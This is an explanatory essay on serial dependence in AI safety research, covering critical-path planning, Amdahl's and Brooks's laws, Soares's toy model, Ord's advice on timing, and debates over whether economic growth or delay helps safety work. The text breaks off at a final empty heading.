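# Serial dependence in AI safety research: what can only be done in sequence, and what follows for when to do it

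## What it means for research to be serial

AI safety research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and how to keep powerful systems from causing great harm. In any field, research is serial when its steps must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. Parallel research can be divided among people or machines and done at the same time. Most research programmes contain some of both, and the balance between them determines how much extra staff can help.

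If a thousand able people joined AI safety tomorrow, some jobs would finish sooner almost at once. For example, a team that reads transcripts of AI models' conversations to find deceptive answers could give each newcomer a share of the transcripts. Extra people would hardly speed up work that depends on an earlier result nobody has yet. If there is no good account of what it is for a model to have a goal, researchers who want to identify goals from a model's internal workings do not know what to look for, however many of them there are. Some researchers think that the work which decides whether powerful AI is safe is mostly serial in this way and needs many calendar years, a position called here the strong serial view. If it is right, it gives a reason to begin such work early and to avoid shortening the time left before powerful AI. But "serial" is used for several different things in this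 debate, and not all of them support that conclusion.

### Person-years, calendar years and the critical path

A person-year is the work one researcher does in a year. Ten people over three years and thirty people over one year both supply thirty person-years, but the two are interchangeable only if the work can be divided among thirty people working at the same time. The minimum duration of a body of research, D, is the fewest calendar years it would take with unlimited staff.

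Engineers have had a way of finding D since the 1950s. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, Kelley and Walker (1959) drew each job in a project as an arrow and joined the arrows in the order the jobs had to happen. The longest chain of dependent jobs from start to finish is the critical path, and a delay to any job on it delays the whole project by the same amount.

In a hypothetical programme for detecting deception in AI models, researchers must first define deception in a way they can test (two years), then build a detection method on that definition (three years), then try the method out (two years). The trial also needs some models that deceive on purpose, which take one year to make once the definition exists, and a large set of transcripts, whose labelling takes twelve person-years and can start at any time. With one labeller, the transcripts take twelve years and the programme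 fourteen. With two, the programme takes eight years. With three, the transcripts are ready after four years, a year before the method. The critical path then runs through definition, method and trial, which together take seven years, and adding more labellers doesn't shorten the programme further.

Kelley and Walker called a job with time to spare a "floater". Building the deceptive models is a floater because it takes one year and has three available, so it can start two years late without harm. Every job also has a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take no matter how much money or staff is added. D is the length of the longest chain when every job runs at its crash duration.

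The method fits research less well than construction. Kelley and Walker assumed that each job ends before the next begins, but researchers often start on a method when the definition is only half finished, and then the true minimum is less than seven years. The planner must also know what the jobs are. Kelley and Walker wanted to extend the method to applied research with a "well-defined objective" and uncertain durations, but reported unresolved difficulties, partly philosophical. Much of AI safety does not have a well-defined objective yet, so any figure for D there is a judgement about tasks that nobody has fully listed.

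### Amdahl's law

The standard arithmetic for mixed work comes from computing. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the idea that designers could get fast computers simply by wiring many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary use went on housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought that a special-purpose machine might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third. So however many processors shared the rest, the machine would run at most five to seven times as fast. Amdahl's paper contains no equations, and the formula that bears his name came later. In research terms it reads:

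time = serial years + parallel person-years / number of people

A programme with 10 serial years and 400 parallel person-years takes forty people 10 + 10 = 20 years and four hundred people 11. Adding the thousand recruits to the four hundred shortens it to about 10.3 years, a saving of less than nine months. The serial part is only 10 of the 410 person-years, under 2.5 percent of the labour, but it then takes up 97 percent of the time. Lecture notes such as UMSL's *Moore's Law* give the general limit. If a share P of the work can run in parallel, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − P), which here is 41 times the pace of a lone researcher.

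The formula adds the times for the serial and parallel parts, which is a little too pessimistic when people can do the parallel work alongside the chain, as the labellers did. The total is then closer to the longer of the two, though still at least ten years. The formula also assumes that the size of the job is fixed. In a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential share can become negligible on larger problems, which makes using many processors efficient. Likewise, a thousand more safety researchers wouldn't finish the chain any sooner, but they could test far more models against far more attacks in the same ten years, and that might be well worth paying for.

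### Brooks's law

People who doubt that adding researchers speeds up research often cite Frederick Brooks's book about software, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks argued that cost rises with the number of workers times the number of months, but progress does not. He gave two reasons, only one of which concerns serial work in the strict sense.

Some tasks have steps that must be done in sequence, and more effort does not finish them sooner. Fred Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought that debugging made many software tasks like this.

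His other reason is that adding people creates extra work, even when the task can be divided. Somebody has to train each newcomer, so training grows in proportion to their number. Coordination grows faster. If every worker must deal with every other, n workers have n(n − 1)/2 lines of communication, which is six for four people and 499,500 for a thousand. In Brooks's example, three people are meant to finish a job of twelve person-months in four months. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, three person-months go to unplanned work. At the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain, with five trained people and one month to do it, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined. From cases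 like this he drew Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

Better management can reduce the time lost to training and communication, but true dependence would remain even if every recruit arrived fully trained and communication took no time. A manager who hires early enough can have newcomers ready when they are needed. In the *Notes and References* to his book, Brooks passed on an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can take on about 30 percent more staff a year without strain, a rate that doubles its size in under three years. Dividing a thousand recruits into a hundred separate teams of ten reduces the lines of communication from 499,500 to 4,500, all within teams. Brooks's law applies only loosely to a research field, because a field is not one late software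 project.

### Four causes of delay

Claims that safety research "takes time" run together at least four causes, and they give different advice about when to start.

The simplest kind is logical dependence, where nobody can pose one question until somebody has answered another. In the example, the detection method depends on the definition in this way. Starting early helps directly, because researchers can pose each question as soon as they have answered the one before it.

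A field may instead lack the people who could take the next step. Training them takes time, and a doctorate takes roughly as long for a thousand students as for one. This is a reason to recruit and teach early, but a field can do that without starting the research itself. Nate Soares (2022) describes a harder case in *a note about differential technological development*. He thinks that, at worst, a new generation must grow up with a half-finished theory, so that its members know enough to see what is still confused and are young enough to replace the whole approach. Their training cannot begin until the earlier research exists, so this delay is also a logical dependence, with a human generation as one of the steps.

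Experiments also take physical time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that some of the computations in training an AI model must wait for earlier ones. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only when the technology improves, for instance when chips run faster. A study of how a model behaves over a year of use likewise takes a year from the day it starts.

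The remaining cause is waiting for an AI system that does not yet exist. Kelley and Walker counted a delivery as a job in the diagram, so the arrival of a much more capable model would look like any other arrow. But this wait is no reason to start early, because the work that depends on the model cannot begin until it arrives. Researchers could shorten the wait by helping to build the system sooner, but that would also shorten T, the number of years until the deadline, when AI is powerful enough for the safety research to be needed. They can at best finish their instruments and test methods beforehand. If a line of work needs fifteen years, and ten of them are years of waiting for a suitable model, starting today would save none of those ten.

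### Minimum duration and diminishing returns

Saying that extra researchers help less and less is different from saying that no number of them could finish before a certain date. Economists usually model the first claim by having the pace of research rise as L^λ, where L is the number of people working at once and λ (lambda) is the parallel-returns exponent. Doubling the staff doubles the pace if λ is 1 and adds nothing if λ is 0. If λ is ¾, a value that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use in one calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, doubling the staff multiplies the pace by about 1.7.

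Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, attribute a λ below 1 to the "stepping on toes" effect. Some effort is wasted when, for example, two researchers independently find the same improvement or two firms race for one patent. AI agents also duplicate work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three laboratories of AI agents working in parallel reached their performance milestones sooner than one laboratory working alone, but they cost about $280 compared with $92, and some of their work was redundant. Jones and Williams distinguish this effect from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. That tendency slows a lone researcher just as it slows a large group, so it is not evidence that the work can't be divided.

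If λ is constant and above zero, research has no minimum duration, so enough people could finish any programme in a week. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test each improvement, probably over several rounds. Soares's toy model, with its 25-year chains, also has a hard minimum.

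The two models can look the same at present staffing. The table compares the programme from the section on Amdahl's law with one that has a constant λ of 0.5, set so that both take forty people twenty years.

| People | Years, with 10 serial years and 400 parallel person-years | Years, with constant λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 400 | 11.0 | 6.3 |
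| 1,400 | 10.3 | 3.4 |
| 40,000 | 10.0 | 0.6 |

With thirty to sixty people, the two always differ by less than half a year, and no real record of research is precise enough to tell them apart. With fourteen hundred people, one takes three times as long as the other. A measured λ therefore describes research near the staffing level at which it was measured, and it cannot by itself establish or rule out a minimum duration. MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting Trammell, suggest that a growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, so that λ falls. λ also falls as staffing grows under Amdahl's formula, where it equals the share of total time spent on parallel work, which is 0.5 with forty people and 0.03 with fourteen hundred.

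### Inherently serial, or serial with present methods

Computer scientists have a strict sense of "inherently serial". *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies it to machine learning, drawing on the theory of P-complete problems. A computer can solve these problems in a reasonable number of steps, but most theorists believe, though they have not proved, that adding processors cannot speed them up very much. Nobody has a comparable theory for research in general, where "serial" usually means that people do not yet know how to divide the work.

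A puzzle from MIT shows how different the two senses can be. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a problem built from "intrinsically sequential computations", as he explains in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019). The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by a very large number, squares that, and so on about 80 trillion times. Extra computers do not help, since each squaring needs the last result. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved it after three and a half years of computing, fifteen years earlier than its designers expected, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019). A separate team with better tools was about to finish after only two months, as MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports. Neither skipped any squarings, but each squaring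 had become much faster. Anyone who knows the two prime numbers behind the puzzle can, however, skip nearly all of them.

Both escapes have counterparts in research. Better tools may shorten every step in a chain, so people who start later may lose little. A new idea may make a whole stretch of the chain unnecessary. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion of theoretical safety research, proposes modest versions, such as taking chores off a theorist's hands and paying expert tutors to answer questions. These shorten the steps without dividing them. One contributor would rather set up a hundred or a thousand small mixed teams in the hope that perhaps one percent succeed. That does not shorten the best possible route either, but it makes it more likely that somebody is on it, so a thousand recruits can be useful even in wholly serial work. It would be a mistake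 to count on such escapes in advance. Amdahl remarked that designers had overcome each sequential bottleneck in turn, but that it was hard at any given time to foresee how they would overcome the next.

### Two meanings of focusing on the near term

Advice to "focus on the near term" can mean working early, which is doing safety research now instead of saving or growing resources for later research. It can also mean aiming at early arrival, which is choosing the research that helps most if powerful AI comes soon.

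Working early and aiming at an early arrival of powerful AI are separate choices, and people can make either without the other. A mathematician who begins a twenty-year theory of machine goals today is working early but aiming at a late arrival, since her theory will be of little use if powerful AI comes in five years. A funder who saves money for a rush of work on whatever models exist three years from now is aiming at an early arrival but waiting to start the work. The strong serial view favours working early, because if a chain of research needs fifteen years, each year's delay in starting it delays its completion by a year. The view doesn't favour aiming at an early arrival in the same way, because if powerful AI is only five years away, nobody can complete that chain in time, even by starting today.

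## The view that calendar years are the scarce resource

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is an early statement of the strong serial view. In it Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether people who worry about AI should hope for a slow economy. He had grown up believing that growth probably accounts for most of what makes modern life better than medieval life, and he still thought this a good guide to any future of steady technical progress. But he expected the future to depend on a race between "Friendly AI" (FAI), designed to be good for people, and AI made without that care.

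Yudkowsky thought that if Friendly AI lost to unsafe AI, the most likely reason would be the "total serial research depth" behind it. Its makers would need a theory of stable self-improvement, explaining how an AI can keep rewriting itself without losing its original goals. He expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insight. People building unsafe AI could more easily combine many separate pieces, and they would gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth supplies more researchers and computers, so he thought it would bring unsafe AI closer by more than it sped up the safety work. He said he would rather live in a world where unsafe AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

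He expected people to reply that a richer world would give more money to safety research, produce more geniuses and find ways to raise human intelligence sooner. He answered that AI research in general would get the money and the geniuses too, and that most of it was pushing towards unsafe AI. He did not recommend slowing the world economy on purpose, because anyone who tried would have very little effect and many ways of trying were risky. He also agreed with a commenter that research is such a small part of the economy that other influences could easily outweigh growth, such as a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow growth but speed up research with military uses. So the argument is about the pace of AI research, for which economic growth is a rough stand-in. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who also write about the future of AI, disagreed with the argument at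 the time.

### A window of 100 years or 35

In the same discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai gave a numerical example of a slightly different version of the worry. In the example, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into unsafe AI and 1 into safe AI. If neither effort grows, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both grow by 5 percent a year along with the economy, it arrives after about 35 years, or nearly 37 if one adds up the yearly amounts.

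In both cases safety researchers have done only 100 of their 2,000 units when unsafe AI arrives, because they always do a tenth as much as the other side. Growth doesn't change that total, but it leaves fewer years in which something could change the ratio. Yudkowsky replied that the most likely change was the growth of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose members care about the problem and which were growing faster than the economy. If safety work grew by 10 percent a year regardless of the economy, for example, it would reach 2,000 units after about 56 years. In the stagnant world that is 44 years before unsafe AI arrives, but in the growing world unsafe AI arrives when researchers have done only about 300 units. Another commenter pointed out that a faster economy would probably help the movement grow too, though he guessed less than proportionally.

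Dai's arithmetic doesn't require any step of the safety work to depend on another, so a person could accept it and reject the strong serial view. Serial dependence adds a limit that money cannot remove. If safe AI also needs a chain of steps lasting fifty years, only people in the stagnant world can finish it, even if every AI researcher in the growing world switches to safety work tomorrow.

### Soares's toy model

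Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave the strong serial view a numerical model in his 2022 note on differential technological development. He was answering researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but say that it helps alignment more, and is therefore good on balance. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

In the model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks it more realistic that 1,800 people would take ten years, with a tenth of them doing the work correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years are four pieces that take 25 calendar years each, and adding people cannot shorten them.

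Four researchers can work on the four long pieces in parallel and finish together after 25 years, so the minimum duration D is 25 years, even though the pieces total 100 person-years. Meanwhile, 36 other people can do the 900 shared person-years of work, each finishing five of the five-year pieces. A field of forty people who do everything correctly would therefore finish as soon as a field of forty thousand.

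Now suppose that powerful AI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare, and that some new research would complete all 900 shared person-years at once but bring AI two years closer. With only 24 years left, each of the four long pieces would be a year short when the AI arrived. Soares calls such a trade "a death sentence" because the field would still fail, despite having done 996 of the 1,000 person-years.

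This result depends on all four pieces being necessary and on an unfinished piece being worth nothing. If a theory that was 96 percent complete gave 96 percent of the protection, losing two years would do much less harm. The loss also depends on where the deadline T lies. In the model, moving it from 40 years to 38 does no harm. Moving it from 20 to 18 also does no harm, because the field would have failed anyway. Soares says his real view is more complicated than the model. He uses the numbers to show how a field can trade time for most of the labour it needs and still end up worse off, not to estimate how long alignment takes.

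One reader asked whether building powerful AI also has long serial parts. If it does, a researcher who speeds up only the parallel parts may not make AI arrive any sooner, and Soares's complaint about that researcher fails. The reader guessed that Soares thinks few serial steps remain in building AI, which is close to what Yudkowsky assumed in 2013. Soares's advice therefore depends on a claim about safety research and also on the claim that extra work on making AI more capable brings the deadline closer.

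### Why concepts might take decades

As a rule of thumb, Soares counts alignment work as more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing AI systems behave. His clearest example is what he calls "AI psychologizing". If people had built minds that were fairly easy to understand, and had good tools for looking inside them, many researchers could divide up the work of finding out what one of those minds was thinking. He could imagine most of the labour in alignment going into this, though he doubted that the field would get that far. He counts work as serial if it needs a theory of minds or of optimisation (roughly, how a system steers towards a goal), or if it needs concepts nobody has yet found. Much current work falls in between. For instance, one reader suggested that researchers who study the insides of AI models must first discover how to interpret a given kind of model, and that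 this step may be serial.

Soares describes a quick and a slow way for a field to get better concepts. The quick way is for someone to withdraw for a few years and rethink the subject. Soares believes this is roughly what it took to produce Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. The slow way is to wait for a new generation to replace concepts that its teachers got subtly wrong. Soares sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics, though the history may not support him. He also quotes the physicist Max Planck, who thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with them.

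These give very different values of D. A single five-year retreat would fit before a deadline ten years away. But if the field must replace its concepts three times, a case Soares raises, the total is thirty years even at ten years per replacement. He thought the 25 years in his model was already fast for this kind of change, and very optimistic about what people can do in a hurry.

Soares uses the same reasoning to answer people who would rather wait. He imagines a conscientious AI developer who says alignment will be easier with a dangerous system available to study. The developer admits that few calendar years may be left by then, but expects far more researcher-years because the best minds and plenty of money will move to the problem. Soares expects only "a handful of years if we're lucky" at that point. He thinks several groups will make the key discoveries at about the same time, much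 of the knowledge will be public or easy to steal, and somebody will talk themselves into going ahead. Even if the talent did arrive, he thinks it would come too late for a field that still had to replace its concepts several times.

Decades of further work would require AI to arrive later than Soares's median forecast, and he does not claim that this is likely. But he thinks that in most futures that go well, people had more time and used it to make major progress on alignment.

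### The wartime objection

A critic of Soares's note observed that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, which may be the most serial human activities. Engineers can divide their work much more easily, and the critic pointed to how fast technology advances in wartime, when governments assign many more people and much more money to it. If making AI safe is mostly engineering, a large effort that starts late might succeed.

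A defender of the note replied that the examples were chosen deliberately. An engineering problem has a specification, the defender argued, but people trying to align powerful AI do not yet know what doing it would involve, even in principle. Once somebody has found a workable framework, an enormous number of engineers could implement and improve it in parallel. On this view, a wartime effort would help with implementing and improving the framework, but it could not begin until somebody had found one.

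According to the reply, the strong serial view applies only to the present stage of the field, which one good idea could end. Another reader thought the field already had usable candidates, including schemes in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, and that insisting on more meant asking for perfection. The defenders denied that they were asking for perfection and quoted Yudkowsky, who would settle for an AI that completed some decisive engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. So the disagreement is mainly about whether the present candidates would meet even that standard.

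The critic also warned that people do not know for certain which work is serial, and that they may need the results of parallel work to find out. A funder who backs only projects that look serial today could easily choose the wrong ones.

### Partial results that may not fit

In Soares's model, researchers can do the 900 parallel person-years whenever they like. *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, by the alignment theorist John Wentworth, gives a reason to think that much of this work is wasted if people do it too early. Wentworth tells a story about seven friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before there were online maps. While Alice looks for the road they will take for most of the way, the others try to help. One works out a route between Monterey and San Luis Obispo, and another picks a petrol station in Paso Robles. Their work is wasted when Alice decides on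 Interstate 5, which bypasses all three places. Two other friends' work is still useful. One bought snacks, and the other noticed that only a couple of easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles and planned a way to the hotel from each.

Wentworth thinks alignment researchers are in the position of Alice's friends. Anyone who works on a side problem needs a solution that will fit the eventual answer to the central problem, without knowing what that answer is. Whoever solves the central problem doesn't face this constraint, because redoing the side problems afterwards takes comparatively little work. He considers a side result that does not fit "completely worthless" and thinks it should not count even as a small contribution.

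If he is right about most of the parallel work, Soares's model is too optimistic. If the five-year pieces cannot usefully begin until researchers have finished the four long ones, D rises from 25 years to 30, and a deadline 26 years away is too close.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, objected that many fields have no single central problem. For example, people improve the training data, network designs and hardware of AI systems separately, and most of the improvements work well together. Wentworth answered that in such fields somebody has already solved the central problem. His answer is hard to apply to alignment because, as Greenblatt noted, many people didn't notice when deep learning had got past its central problem. A mechanical engineer in the discussion found both patterns in his trade. When people design something new, such as a surgical robot, the hardest part is usually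 finding out what it must do, and a good design is useless if they get that wrong. But robotics as a whole advances through many small improvements.

Wentworth accepts that researchers can sensibly prepare for one main route if they have grounds to give it, say, a 65 percent chance. His warning applies when nobody can even list the possible routes. Another participant thought scattered efforts could still be worthwhile for the field, since one might unexpectedly solve the central problem. Wentworth replied that people can often tell in advance which work will be useless.

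A later commenter added two characters to the story. The Time Buyer finds stopgaps that hold off disaster until Alice finishes. The Trip Canceler persuades everyone to stay home, or at least to leave later.

### From theory to delay

Soares advises against giving up calendar time for parallel progress. Some researchers justify advancing capabilities by saying they make two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. He thinks this alignment work is usually parallel, so it doesn't relieve the shortage of time for serial work. He was fairly confident that a large share of the people developing stronger AI for such reasons at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and FAIR (Meta's research laboratory) were doing more harm than good. One reader asked him for figures, suspecting that a project's effect on when AI arrives is often small compared with its other effects, such as changing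 the attitudes of the people who will build it.

Soares was more willing to take risks for theory. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions, could also help somebody build stronger AI. He favoured it anyway, because it is much more serial than most alignment research and because a theory powerful enough to improve AI greatly would also solve a good part of the alignment problem. Its researchers also tend not to publish record-breaking AI systems. He still wanted them to be careful about what they published. An unusual idea is less likely than a mainstream one to bring AI closer, but if it does, it may bring AI closer by more, since other people might not have had the same idea for years. He also didn't want everybody to take up agent foundations, which he thought would probably fail.

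MIRI moved from research of this kind to campaigning for delay. According to a strategy update (MIRI 2024), the institute began in 2000 by trying to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings better morals. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It later spent several years building communities of people concerned about risks from AI, made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this last effort had "largely failed".

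In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It kept some alignment research going, but doubted that this would produce results in time unless policy gave the field more years. Most of its researchers took part in a poll that autumn, and they forecast artificial general intelligence in a median of nine years and a mean of 14.6. A 25-year chain of research would end 16 years after that median date, so people who believe in such a chain have to look for ways to delay artificial general intelligence.

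MIRI's new policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. In 2013 Yudkowsky had not wanted to spend effort on slowing the economy, but by 2023 he was calling in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. It thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described the objective of MIRI's public work as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

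Some people at MIRI disagreed with parts of this. Lisa Thiergart thought that research was still the institute's greater strength, and she wanted more technical work in support of regulation, for example on safety standards. Soares and Yudkowsky were more pessimistic than the plan reflected. According to MIRI, both believed that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human cognition first and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. That would add another long step before alignment work could begin. One reader of Soares's note guessed that highly enhanced adults were possible in thirty years, which is longer than the entire timeline in Soares's toy model.

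MIRI has kept to its new course since then. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed terms that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep the safe uses of AI they already have. Their colleagues in the MIRI Technical Governance Team summarized the main measures as limits on the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain AI research. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), mostly covered interviews, public events and governance papers. On its website MIRI now describes the situation as an emergency that its efforts failed to prevent, and it does not expect the field to solve alignment before the leading companies build superintelligence.

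Such an agreement would lengthen T without shortening D. On the strong serial view, it would therefore help only if people used the extra years for the slow theoretical work. By 2024, MIRI itself was doing much less alignment research than before.

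## The view that most of the work can wait or be shared out

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord advised people to leave most research on specific risks until later. (An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.) His example was someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer, which is close to the agent foundations work MIRI was concentrating on at the time.

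She might learn afterwards that AI was not the most important risk, or that she had picked the wrong part of it. Mainstream AI researchers might have done the work anyway, or regulation might have mattered more. Ord thought nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but that she had relied on luck unnecessarily. He called the general problem nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. Later researchers may also have tools that make the same work easier. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

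### What Ord would do first

Ord favoured three kinds of work before the threat came into view. The first was course setting, or deciding what to aim for, because a movement heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course early. The second was self-improvement, such as taking a degree or making an organisation less likely to collapse, because the benefits last for the rest of a career or the life of the organisation. The third was growth. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, since recruits recruit others. These general resources keep their value even if the important risk turns out to be a different one.

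Ord put serial depth, the need to do some steps in order, last on his list and called it the factor he was "least certain of". It would plainly be wrong to save all research labour for the final year, so some should come earlier, but he did not know how many years earlier. Examples from the business literature suggested a couple of years at most, and he could not say how this consideration compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

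Ord thought there was plenty of time. In a survey of 174 experts by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among a group of leading AI researchers it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. If direct research needs a two-year lead, it could have waited until at least the late 2030s. If it needs Soares's 25 years, it had to start at once to be ready by 2040, or within ten years to be ready by 2050. Ord and Soares could therefore agree about every other factor and still give opposite advice, because they assume very different lead times (D). Ord's short lead time comes from business, where a team usually knows what it is trying to make. That is a poor guide to a field whose researchers, according to Soares's defenders, cannot yet say what success would involve.

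Ord allowed for some early research on specific risks because it can show whether a risk is credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and keep supporters from losing interest in something that stays abstract. He valued it for these effects and not for the results themselves, but the two can be hard to separate. Working out a testable definition of deception, for example, helps later researchers see the problem clearly and also completes the first step in a chain of research. If nobody does such work, people may see the problem almost as poorly in twenty years as they do today.

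He recommended putting more effort into general resources "over the next decade" and more into specific research in later decades. That decade ended in 2024, so someone who accepts his whole argument, including his doubts about serial depth, could well favour direct research now.

### Christiano's five claims

A year before Ord's essay, Paul Christiano disputed Yudkowsky's argument that growth leaves too little time for serial work. In the discussion of *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, he said the argument needed five claims to all be true. Yudkowsky replied with odds for most of them.

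| Claim, as Christiano stated it | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Future welfare depends most on whether people build Friendly AI or unsafe AI | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| 2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant AI work is already under way | No odds, because he thought it irrelevant |
| 3. Which kind people build depends mainly on whether they have a theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable | Merged with claim 4 |
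| 4. Compared with work on unsafe AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth | 2:1 to 4:1 that Friendly AI has insight-heavy problems that parallelize badly by comparison |
| 5. One percent more economic activity this year has a real effect on how parallel the relevant AI work is | 10:1 or better, though he did not think it separate from claim 1 |

Christiano did not see how anyone could give any of the five more than a 50 percent chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1 percent. Multiplying Yudkowsky's odds gives between 51 and 66 percent. Christiano also thought the effect would be tiny even if the whole story were true. He guessed that a year of 1 percent higher productivity would then make the future 0.002 percent worse, or 0.00002 percent after allowing for how unlikely the story was. Growth also makes war less likely, and he expected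 that benefit to be several orders of magnitude larger than the harm.

Yudkowsky complained that anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He could "prove" that nobody would ever reach the moon by listing many things that supposedly had to happen first and leaving out the alternative routes. Christiano replied that most events that did happen really were unlikely beforehand. He also thought that the negation of Yudkowsky's story covered every other way things might go, rather than being another long story. For example, there might be one good and one bad approach to AI, with people choosing between them at random. Or people might be able to tell good approaches from bad ones by thinking about it in advance. He thought that parallel work does no harm in most such cases and helps in some.

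Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Christiano was estimating how much growth matters, while Yudkowsky wanted to know only whether its effect on AI was good or bad, which he thought he could settle by asking which kind of AI needs more serial time. Someone choosing between charities that promote growth needs an estimate like Christiano's, but someone deciding when to start safety research can ignore most of the table, because claims 1 and 5 could be false and safety research could still take decades. That decision depends on the merged claim, which Yudkowsky himself called the main weak point. In 2013 Yudkowsky, the view's leading proponent, gave it odds of 2:1 to 4:1, or a 67 to 80 percent chance of being right.

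In later rounds Christiano argued that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so one should look for things that growth does not speed up fully, such as wars, accidents and natural disasters. He reasoned that a faster-growing world would suffer fewer of these before reaching any given technology. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case in which this makes AI safer. Christiano imagined people deciding whether to run an AI or delay, and choosing correctly because they were better educated and not fighting a war. Yudkowsky answered that growth would only bring them to the same decision sooner, after less serial thought. He traced much of the disagreement to an older one about whether a single AI project could improve itself so suddenly that it left everyone else behind. Christiano thought this unlikely, but he expected education and good debate to help even if it happened.

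### Longer working lives

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions and argued that growth makes research less parallel. If an economy grows without adding many people, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done, and fewer newcomers have to learn the subject from the beginning. She thought growth was more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because improvements such as self-driving cars and better coffee lids give a researcher more hours to think.

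But things that speed up safety researchers, such as cars and coffee, also speed up the people building unsafe AI. Suppose that a chain of safety research takes 60 years at today's pace, that careers last 40 years, and that a successor needs five years to catch up. The chain then takes 65 years. If unsafe AI is due in 62 years, the safety researchers finish three years too late. Now suppose growth doubles everyone's pace. Unsafe AI arrives in 31 years, but one person can finish the chain in 30, a year ahead of it. The safety side wins because it no longer has to hand the work over. The equal speed-up did not itself help, because it halved both times. Without those five years of catching up, the chain would have beaten unsafe AI by two years in the slow world and by one in the fast world.

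The result changes if growth mainly adds people. Twice as many AI developers might still bring unsafe AI forward to 31 years, while the safety chain would still take 65. Grace saw no obvious reason for the number of AI researchers to change much, but Yudkowsky expected a wealthier planet to have more of them. Grace's argument also requires growth to speed up thinking itself. If an idea needs ten years to mature in someone's mind no matter how much time she saves on errands, growth brings unsafe AI sooner without shortening the safety chain.

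### Speeding up safety and capabilities together

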